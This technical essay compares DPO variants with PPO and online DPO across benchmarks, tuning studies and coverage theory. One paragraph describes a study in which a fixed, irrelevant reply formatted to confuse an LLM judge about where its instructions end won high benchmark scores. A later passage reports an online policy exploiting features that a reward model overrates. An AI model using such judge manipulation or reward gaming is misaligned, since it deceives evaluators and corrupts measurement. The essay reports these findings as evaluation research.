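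Meng and colleagues claimed the largest improvement. The largest lead of their method, SimPO, over DPO was 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judges responses to 500 difficult prompts. On MT-Bench the methods were almost indistinguishable. Meng and colleagues also tuned DPO and the other losses, which makes their comparison more careful than most.

### What a GPT-4 judge rewards

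GPT-4 is a reasonable stand-in for a human rater. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of comparisons with a clear winner, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%. They also found that LLM judges can favour the first answer, longer answers, and answers in their own style.

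Length matters most for DPO and its variants, because preference training often makes answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues measured the effect of length by asking GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or wordy and comparing those answers with its normal ones. The brief answers won 22.9% of the time and the wordy ones 64.3%.

Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length. It then calculates the win rate the model would have if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the brief and wordy versions scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Meng's 6.4 points for SimPO are a length-controlled figure, so longer answers alone don't explain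 them.

The correction adjusts only for length, so a judge may still give higher scores for lists, headings or a confident tone. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They wrote a single fixed reply, unrelated to any question, whose layout confuses the judge about where its instructions end. The reply got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

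None of the variant papers did anything like that. A milder problem is that training can raise the judge's ratings of a model more than it raises people's. Meng and colleagues' best SimPO model, built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% against GPT-4 Turbo. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote, it ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, a good but much more modest result.

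### The same models on tests with fixed answers

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) followed Meng's four training set-ups but scored the models on six benchmarks that need no judge. These cover maths, reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. The instruction-following benchmark, IFEval, uses a program to check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit. In the table, "Base" means that the model first went through SFT on public data, and "Instruct" means that the developer had already turned it into a chat model.

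| Average over six benchmarks | Mistral 7B Base | Llama 3 8B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.4 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 38.2 |
| IPO | 26.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

SimPO beat DPO in all four set-ups when GPT-4 was the judge, but in only one of the four in this table. ORPO is far ahead on Mistral Base and last, or tied for last, on the two Instruct models. Most of its lead on Mistral Base comes from IFEval, where it scored 28.4 and DPO scored 11.1. Liu and colleagues write that ORPO has the highest average on both Base models, but in their results three methods have a higher average on Llama 3 Base, including one that isn't in this table.

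On the Instruct models, all five methods scored slightly below the model they started from. The training may still have been useful, since a chat model can improve in ways that these benchmarks miss, but the scores suggest that a win on AlpacaEval 2 is weak evidence of better maths or reasoning. The table doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so I would not read anything into differences of half a point.

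### Tuning every loss equally

Researchers usually give their own new method more attention than the baseline. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tried eight losses, each with at least six values of β and four learning rates, in several combinations of model and data, and compared the best result of each loss.

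They first had to make ORPO comparable, because its original form merges SFT with preference training and has no β. With Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback, this one-stage form had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When the group ran SFT first and then used only ORPO's preference term, the win rate was 24.1%, against 23.4% for DPO. Merging the two stages, which was ORPO's main selling point, had therefore lowered its win rate by about 9 points. In the larger 8-billion-parameter experiment, adding and tuning a β raised ORPO's result by another 3.5 points and that of ASFT, a related loss, by 8.3 points. These gains from tuning are as large as those many papers report for a new method over an old one.

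On a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight losses produced summaries that beat the reference summaries in 90.2% to 92.6% of comparisons, with DPO at 91.2%. The figure for ASFT was 87.2%. With 500 test prompts, the margin of error on each figure is roughly 2.5 points, so the other seven methods are tied.

The 8-billion-parameter chat experiment separated the methods more clearly, though along a line that few of the original papers had discussed:

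| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% |
| ORPO, after SFT and with β | Pairwise | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% |

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so it doesn't change if both rise by the same amount. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. All four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones, both here and with Mistral 7B. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight methods rank highest, so if the type of loss made no difference, the chance of the four pairwise losses coming out on top in a given comparison would be 1 in 70.

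This is a little surprising, because DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer, and a pointwise loss is one way to guard against that. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which doesn't help rank them. Their smaller experiments support the idea, but it remains a hypothesis.

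SimPO's lead over DPO is 2.5 points, and each score has a margin of error of nearly 2. Meng and colleagues had found a 7.5-point lead on the same benchmark with the slightly older Llama 3 8B and the same public datasets. Equal tuning probably explains the smaller gap, though the model version differs too. The group concludes that, after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse. For the pairwise losses, I think "about as well" is right, though SimPO or ORPO may still have a small real advantage.

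Comparisons this thorough are hard for a small lab. Eight losses with 24 settings each make 192 runs. At the earlier estimate of 45 GPU-hours per DPO run, they would take 8,640 GPU-hours, or 45 days on eight GPUs, for one model and one dataset. A group with four GPUs can propose and test a new loss in a week, but it can't easily find out whether the loss beats a well-tuned DPO.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, had Google's hardware and used more than 30,000 chip-hours on over 3,500 runs. They compared 17 algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trying three values for each of three settings. A larger model judged the results against the SFT model:

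| Method | Summarisation | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| GPO | 64% | 49% |
| DRO | 61% | 58% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| EXO | 51% | 48% |

No direct variant beat DPO on either task. The abstract lists IPO among the consistently best methods, which seems inconsistent with its 51% on dialogue. Each comparison used only 200 prompts and a judge that was about 70% accurate, so gaps of a few points are noise, but gaps of 10 or 20 points probably aren't. The study didn't include ORPO or SimPO. It also used an online version of DPO that collected new preferences during training, so DPO's high score may not apply to the offline method that most universities used.

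### Twenty variants on one maths test

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the broadest comparison of DPO losses. Its main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants. Each method was run five times, for a total of 100 runs, with a different seed each time to vary random choices such as the order of the data. The preference pairs were the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and the trained models were evaluated on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours, which almost any lab could afford.

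DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average. Eleven variants did better and eight did worse:

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. With 19 comparisons, though, that threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 62% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons and gives a threshold of 0.0026. Only SimPO's p-value is below this threshold, and SimPO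 performed worse than DPO. The paper's main result is therefore that none of the variants significantly outperforms DPO.

Li compares this with *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), a study of generative adversarial networks (GANs) by Lucic, Kurach and colleagues. In a GAN, one network learns to make images by competing with a second that tries to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many losses for GANs. The study found that most of these could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beat the original. Li thinks both fields put the most work into the loss, which mattered least.

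The histories look similar, but the experiments differ. Lucic and colleagues searched for good settings for each loss, while Li used the same configuration for all the variants. Gorbatovski's study is a closer counterpart to Lucic's, and it also found little difference among the pairwise losses.

### What "no significant gain" means with five seeds

ORPO's gain of 4.1 points would be significant in a paper that compared only ORPO with DPO, since the uncorrected 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. It's right to apply the correction here, because the best of 19 variants could look better than DPO by chance, but failing the stricter test isn't evidence that the gain is zero.

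Li also greatly overstates the power of the test, claiming that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1 point. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. By a standard power calculation, a variant with the same spread would need a gain of about 4.6 points for five seeds to detect it 80% of the time without the correction, and nearly 8 points with it. A real gain of 3 points would pass the corrected test less than one time in ten. So very large gains from the losses are unlikely at these settings, but some of the losses may still give gains of a few points, which is what their inventors mostly claimed.

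A second experiment in the same paper gives some evidence that IPO's gain is real. The experiment compared five methods with three seeds each, and every IPO run (52.0% to 52.5%) beat every DPO run (48.2% to 49.6%). Li puts the effect of the loss at about 1 point, which doesn't fit well with that gap or with the 15.7-point gap between ORPO and SimPO.

The two best variants, ORPO and DPOP, both help keep the chosen answers probable. ORPO's loss is mostly SFT on those answers, and DPOP adds a penalty when their probability falls. Plain SFT on correct solutions scored 54.4%, higher than any of the 20 losses. Keeping the correct solution probable may simply help on maths problems with one right answer, but chat datasets, where the chosen answer is only the better of two, may behave differently.

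The records have problems too. The original software ignored the seed when it ordered the data, so supposedly different runs were identical. Li found and disclosed this bug, fixed it, and retrained some of the models. But the paper reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss on all five seeds, while its table gives every variant a spread in accuracy. Identical runs should produce identical scores, so it isn't clear where the spread came from, or the p-values that depend on it.

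Some of Li's descriptions of the variants don't match the methods either. Li describes DPOP as "preference-weighted", while Liu's survey describes it as DPO with the penalty just mentioned. Li describes EXO as "exponentiated gradient", but it is short for Exact Preference Optimization, which the survey describes as minimising a different KL divergence. The survey's R-DPO penalises long answers, whereas Li's RDPO has a "robust divergence penalty". Li also uses ODPO, the usual abbreviation for Amini's offset method, to mean online DPO. These may be mistakes in a table, or the code may implement something else under a familiar name.

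### SimPO's worst and best results

Li says the variants ran with their published default settings. The configuration sets SimPO's β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, but Meng and colleagues used a β of 2 or 2.5, at least 20 times as high.

The choice of β changes the target in SimPO's loss, which is for the chosen answer to lead the rejected one by γ/β in average log-probability per token. With γ = 0.5 and β = 2, the target is 0.25, so the chosen answer's tokens must be on average about 1.3 times as probable as the rejected answer's. With β = 0.1, the target is 5, or about 150 times as probable, which hardly any pair of readable answers can reach.

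When the chosen answer has a comfortable lead of 2, the pair's update weight is 0.03 with β = 2, so the pair has little further effect on training. With β = 0.1 the weight is still 0.57, and training keeps pushing the two answers apart. This resembles the unlikelihood training that broke down in the DPO paper. The loss of 11.5 points applies to this configuration and is weak evidence about SimPO with the settings Meng and colleagues recommend.

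The same configuration came first with the 7-billion-parameter model. SimPO solved 85.8% of the problems, DPO 83.9%, IPO 81.4%, KTO 80.2% and SFT 76.4%. Li concludes that rankings reverse with scale and recommends SimPO for models of this size.

SimPO's lead over DPO is 26 of 1,319 problems, and each method effectively has one run because the 7-billion-parameter runs predate the fix to the seeds. The lead also depends on how answers are scored. The strict score counts a number only in the required format, while the flexible score also accepts a number elsewhere in the text. On the flexible score, DPO is first with 85.0% and SimPO is fourth of the five with 81.0%.

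It is also uncertain whether scale caused the reversal, because Li trained the largest model with LoRA but updated all the weights of the smaller ones. To separate the two effects, Li repeated three methods with LoRA at 3 billion parameters and found almost no change. But the SFT and SimPO scores match those of the original full-training runs to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if LoRA was really switched on. Training also took about 12 minutes at 3 billion parameters and 330 minutes at 7 billion. A model little more than twice as large shouldn't take 27 times as long to train, so something else probably changed as well.

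### Changing the data instead

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead kept plain DPO and its settings fixed and changed the preference data. They trained two SFT models on each of five public datasets. The score is an average over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction following. "ORPO mix" in the table is the name of a dataset and doesn't mean that the ORPO loss was used.

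| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mix | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Training on UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Zephyr and most tests of the variants, raised Llama's score by 1.3 points. Training on TuluDPO with the same loss raised it by 3.9.

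The group built UltraMix, the last dataset in the table, from the other five. A 70-billion-parameter model labelled each prompt's topic, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model scored both answers. In four of the datasets, the reward model preferred the rejected answer in 20 to 30% of pairs. Some of those labels may still be right, since reward models often disagree with people too. Djuhera and colleagues dropped these pairs, along with poor prompts, very easy prompts, duplicates and chosen answers with low scores. They then added back maths, code and instruction-following examples. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and it gave the best average on all eight models they tried.

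They chose those additions after seeing where the first version of UltraMix did badly on the benchmarks, so the final scores partly reflect tuning to those benchmarks. For Llama, the largest gain over TuluDPO was on TruthfulQA, and the original UltraFeedback contains some of that benchmark's questions. The datasets also differ in size, so a larger one may have meant more training as well as better examples.

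Six of the 14 benchmarks are the same six that Liu and colleagues used, which allows a rough comparison between changing the loss and changing the data. With Llama 3 8B Base, the best and worst of Liu's nine losses were 3.4 points apart. With Llama 3.1 8B, the range across the five existing datasets was 4.0 points, or 6.1 with UltraMix included. With Mistral 7B, ORPO's unusually good result widens the range for losses to 6.4 points. Data probably matters more than the choice among reasonable pairwise losses, but these numbers don't support the idea that the loss is irrelevant. An experiment that varied both on the same model, with equal tuning, would be a better test.

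## What can experiments on fixed data miss?

Training every DPO loss on the same stored pairs takes little compute and isolates the effect of the loss, but the trained model generates its own answers, many of which are unlike any in the pairs. Between April and June 2024, five groups compared training on stored answers with methods that also use new answers from the model being trained. The new answers improved results in most of their tests, with gains that ranged from less than one point to much larger.

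### Coverage

Training on a preference pair changes the probability of every answer, including those outside the pair. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show why in *The Importance of Online Data*, using a toy model with three equally likely answers, each described by two features: A is (1, 0), B is (½, ½) and C is (0, 1). If the data contain only pairs in which people prefer B to C, training raises the weight on the first feature and lowers the weight on the second. If each weight moves by 1, A, which is not in the data, ends up with 67% of the probability, B with 24% and C with 9%.

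The chosen answer, B, has become less likely, and the model now tends to produce A, which nobody has rated. If A is better than B, the model has generalised well. Song and colleagues show that DPO can improve a model in this way even while both answers in the pair lose probability. But if A is nonsense, nothing in the data will correct the mistake.

Coverage describes how well a dataset represents the answers that a policy might give. Song and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset, and define coverage as a limit C on a ratio:

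π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt x and answer y

If C is 10, the policy makes no answer more than ten times as likely as the reference model does. Global coverage means this limit holds for every possible policy. Local coverage is a much weaker condition, because the limit only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, while RLHF needs only local coverage. Both methods aim to limit drift from the reference model. RLHF measures drift on answers the policy has just generated, so it detects drift toward new kinds of answers. DPO measures drift only on the stored answers.

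*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which the reference model writes A and B 50% of the time each and never writes C. The training data contains one comparison, with A preferred to B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a policy that always writes A has the same loss as one that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. Under PPO, any probability on C would make the penalty for drifting from the reference model infinite. Real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, so in practice the difference between the two methods is one of degree.

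The proof also gives little indication of how large the difference should be. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, it guarantees only that RLHF's drift is at most 2R/β. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, the bound is a KL divergence of 100, which is more than Song and colleagues measured in any of their summarisation models.

Song and colleagues kept the DPO loss on stored pairs and had the policy write extra answers, which they used only to measure and penalise drift. No reward model scored the new answers. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the hybrid method, HyPO, cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, with GPT-4 as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. Better control of drift therefore helps even without new labels.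 Song and colleagues note that published PPO results on the summarisation task were still higher, so scoring the new answers probably helps as well.

### DPO against PPO in 2024

In April 2024, Xu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, asked why DPO led academic benchmarks while products such as ChatGPT used PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for safety and helpfulness. In each pair, the chosen answer was the more helpful one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They scored the results with the dataset's own evaluation models, and measured helpfulness relative to a model that the dataset's creators had released.

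| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| + SFT on the dataset's safe answers first | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| + drop pairs with two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| + drop pairs with two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the general SFT model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
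| PPO after SFT on safe answers | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Much of DPO's safety problem came from the data and the starting model. For borrowed datasets, Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on suitable answers from the same data before DPO. The first DPO run skipped this step, and adding a version of it gained 16 points. Filtering the pairs gained another 24. A lab could make all these changes without generating any text.

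The changes did not make DPO both safe and helpful. The safest offline model was trained without the pairs in which both answers were safe, and those are the pairs that teach helpfulness. PPO did well on both measures, with or without the extra SFT.

The gap was smaller on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 chose PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and rated the rest as ties. PPO also beat iterative DPO, which trains on new answers from the model itself, by 36% to 28%.

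Xu and colleagues also found that some PPO baselines are poor. With a batch size of 64, PPO reduced a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the success rate to 44.4%. A researcher who had stopped at the first result would have concluded that PPO makes the model worse.

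On dialogue, however, the same three changes raised PPO's average score, as measured by a separate reward model, only from 0.706 to 0.718. DPO scored 0.611 and iterative DPO 0.678, both below PPO without the changes. Tuning therefore explains little of PPO's lead on dialogue, though weak PPO baselines may explain some of DPO's early wins.

Two months later, the Tülu 2 group published a broader comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with both methods on five datasets. Each PPO reward model learned from the same pairs as the corresponding DPO model. The scores are averages across six categories of ability, measured with 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

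| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. If the methods were equally good, PPO would lead on all five datasets about 3% of the time, so the advantage is probably real, though small.

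Ivison and colleagues ranked preference data as the choice with the largest effect, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used during PPO. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and the best data improved instruction following and truthfulness by more than 8 points over the SFT model. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the overall average from 62.2 to 62.8, although maths improved by 5 points. Adding more maths and coding prompts during PPO slightly lowered the average.

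This ranking supports a small lab's decision to use DPO and spend its effort on data. Xu's results suggest that training offline hurts performance more, but they come from a dataset that was a poor match for the starting model. UltraFeedback's answers come from many models and cover many subjects, which may have left less for PPO to add.

### The same pairs and the same loss

A comparison of DPO with PPO changes the loss, the reward model and the source of the answers at once. In May 2024, Tang, Guo and colleagues isolated the source of the answers in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using the IPO loss for every main run. The offline policy trained on stored pairs, while the online policy trained on its own new answers, ranked by a preference model that had learned from those same pairs. An 11-billion-parameter model labelled the data and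 judged the results in place of human raters. Most policies had 770 million parameters.

Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The Google DeepMind group tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs but used one configuration for the online runs, so any advantage from tuning went to the offline runs.

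The researchers then tested explanations for the gap. They saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on the same pairs in shuffled order. On most datasets, this policy did little better than an ordinary offline policy, though on Chatbot Arena it came close to the online result. Training on answers from the finished online policy, which were much better than the original ones, helped even less.

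This result can still fit the coverage explanation, even though the shuffled dataset contains everything that the online policy saw. The starting model would hardly ever write an answer from late in the run, and information about that answer is of little use until the policy has moved in that direction. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling did harm only when there was a lot of it, and that offline training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. Coverage seems to matter relative to the policy at each moment, which is also consistent with Song's drift penalty.

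The most awkward result for offline research is that, in this experiment, a policy's accuracy at ranking stored pairs predicted almost nothing about the quality of its writing. Offline policies learned to rank 60 to 70% of the pairs correctly. Online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing, but wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, accuracy had almost no correlation with writing quality. Accuracy on stored pairs is the easiest measurement for a small lab to make because it needs no generation and no judge.

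The gap between offline and online training narrowed slowly as policies grew. Offline runs still trailed at up to 11 billion parameters, though on two of three tasks shuffled online data became a much better substitute for real online training. Tang and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues studied when new answers matter. The team, which included four of the DPO paper's authors, built tasks with a known reward. In one, shorter answers were always better, so the starting model rarely wrote the best answers. In another, the best length was the dataset's average, which the starting model already produced often.

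New answers helped a great deal in the first task, where the best answers were rare, and DPO trained on them beat both offline DPO and PPO. They made almost no difference in the second task, where the best answers were common and all the methods performed about equally. In a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, two other online algorithms improved when they trained on more recent answers. The difference between the first two tasks may explain why the 2024 comparisons disagree about the size of the gap, since a dataset that mainly requires small improvements on what the model already does can hide the weakness of offline training.

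### Iterative and online DPO

A lab can put generation back without changing the DPO loss. One round works as follows:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model or an LLM judge scores them.
3. The best answer becomes the chosen one and the worst becomes the rejected one.
4. The policy trains on the new pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

A round of iterative DPO covers a whole dataset, and a project may run three or four rounds, whereas a round of online DPO lasts for a single weight update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this difference with one number, s, the number of updates before the generating model receives the latest weights. Online DPO has s = 1, and offline DPO has an infinite s.

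The Meta group trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on real user prompts. The same open 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers in every run. The offline run also used the model's own answers, all generated before training began, so it had none of the mismatch that hurt DPO in Xu's first experiment.

| Training | Updates before a refresh | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
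|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little under half of online DPO's gain on both benchmarks. That is a large improvement for a single batch of answers, but the 30-point gap between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is several times the largest lead that Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO over DPO. Online DPO and GRPO each scored highest on one benchmark, and the choice between these two algorithms mattered less than the switch from a fixed batch to fresh answers.

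The ranking of the methods is more believable than the size of the gains. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled, but an 8-billion-parameter model that beats GPT-4 Turbo in 83% of comparisons has probably learned some of the traits that LLM judges score highly. Lanchantin and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint using the same reward model they had used to train it.

Refreshing every 5 or 10 updates gave most of the benefit, which fits Tang's finding that slightly old answers do no harm. It also makes the engineering easier, because a program can write the answers for several updates in one large batch. A small lab can stop training while it generates, so the two jobs don't have to run on the GPUs at the same time. Lanchantin and colleagues instead used separate GPUs for each job, with 32 H200s for training and another 8 for generation.

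The earlier timings of OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed-Chat allow a rough estimate of the GPU time a university lab would need to run DPO on newly generated answers. Training on 60,000 stored pairs took about 45 GPU-hours. Generating two new answers for each of the 60,000 prompts would add about 135 GPU-hours, and scoring them perhaps 15. One round would therefore take about 200 GPU-hours, or two days on four GPUs, compared with 11 hours for offline DPO. Further rounds would multiply the total unless each used a different part of the prompts. The lab would also need a reward model, though it can now download a good one.

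So the typical academic in Khandelwal's survey had enough compute for one run of iterative DPO, but a search over nine settings would take over two weeks. Four-fifths of the time is spent on work that offline DPO avoids.

### Why new answers help, and when they don't

It isn't obvious that online training should help, because its reward model learns from the same pairs that DPO uses, and new answers from the policy contain no new human opinions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests that it may help because judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one. If a fairly simple reward model can capture what people like, online training only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward model, while offline training has to search among all policies with the same amount of data.

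Tang's measurements fit this idea, because separate preference models ranked pairs more accurately than policies of the same size. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also identifies the separate preference model as a key reason iterative DPO beats the offline version. Zhang's method trains such a model first, then uses its estimated probabilities instead of hard labels in an offline run. If this works broadly, small labs could get part of the online benefit without repeated generation.

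A separate scorer can't be the full explanation, though, because in the Meta experiment the offline run used the same reward model as the online runs and still finished far behind. A theoretical paper, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), suggests that the source of the answers matters too. It proves that for any offline method that samples only from the starting model, the number of pairs needed in the worst case grows with 1/ε², where ε is the remaining error, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many pairs. DPO on new answers avoids this growth if each batch is large enough for the coverage of the problem. Like Song's proofs, this one describes idealised learners and doesn't predict benchmark scores.

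Online training can also do worse than offline training. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared offline and online DPO with 16 answers per prompt and the same external reward model. The offline model improved by about 0.6 on the study's scale within 200 steps and kept the gain. The online model stayed within 0.2 of its starting point and varied much more. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the online policy keeps finding features that the reward model overrates, whereas an offline run uses each score only once.

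An external reward model doesn't always cause this failure. Meta's experiment also used one, and online DPO clearly won. The reward model may have been less reliable in the languages of the *CroCo* study, which would make repeated training against it riskier. Offline training is a reasonable choice when researchers don't trust the reward model on new text.

### Which findings carried over?

Results about data carried over well from DPO to PPO. In Ivison's table, the five datasets rank in the same order under both methods, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. A lab that had compared them with DPO alone would also have picked the best one for PPO. Training on Chatbot Arena data lowered the safety score under both methods, from 91.8 for the starting model to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO.

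The benefit of learning from rejected answers also extended beyond fixed data. Tajwar and colleagues found that offline DPO beat training on the chosen answers alone, on both AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback data. In their artificial tasks, methods that also make bad answers less likely still did better when the answers were newly generated.

PPO outperformed DPO in the 2024 comparisons on dialogue, safety and general chat, contrary to the early impression that DPO matches or beats it. In 2025, online DPO outperformed offline DPO by a wide margin. The exceptions are tasks where the model already often writes the best answers, and cases where the reward model is unreliable. Accuracy on stored preference pairs was not an adequate substitute for testing what a model writes.

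It remains unclear whether DPO variants rank the same in online training as they do on fixed data. Tang and colleagues tested two losses online, and Lanchantin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, but neither study covered SimPO, KTO or ORPO. Spangher's comparison included an online version of DPO, but not both online and offline versions of every variant. Repeating Gorbatovski's 192 tuned runs with one round of new answers each would take about 38,000 GPU-hours at the rate above, or about 200 days on eight GPUs.

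## What did large developers use in the same years?

Large developers used both reinforcement learning and DPO. OpenAI built InstructGPT with PPO in 2022, and Meta used RLHF for Llama 2 Chat in 2023. By summer 2024, Meta and Nvidia had also trained large open models with DPO. Both companies had already run reinforcement learning on preference data, so a lack of hardware can't explain their switch to DPO. Lambert thinks leading developers use direct methods because these methods are simple. A team can change the training data and quickly see the effect.

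Training for several of the later models adds a stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers maths or programming problems, and a program scores the answers, for example by comparing them with known solutions or running tests on the code. The table's InstructGPT entry comes from Ouyang and colleagues, the Olmo 3 entry from the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), and most of the others from Lambert's course.

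| Model | Date | Developer | Preference training and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | OpenAI | PPO, with new answers throughout |
| Llama 2 Chat | July 2023 | Meta | RLHF |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | Nvidia | DPO |
| Llama 3 Instruct | July 2024 | Meta | DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Allen Institute for AI | DPO, partly on the model's own answers, then RLVR |
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | Hugging Face | DPO on reasoning traces, with no reinforcement learning |
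| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Allen Institute for AI | DPO on fixed pairs, then RLVR with a form of GRPO |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Liquid AI | DPO with a correction for length, on semi-online data, then RLVR |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | Nvidia | DPO combined with a related direct method in one offline stage |

All the models in the table that used DPO have open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their flagship models, so outsiders can't tell how much those companies use DPO.

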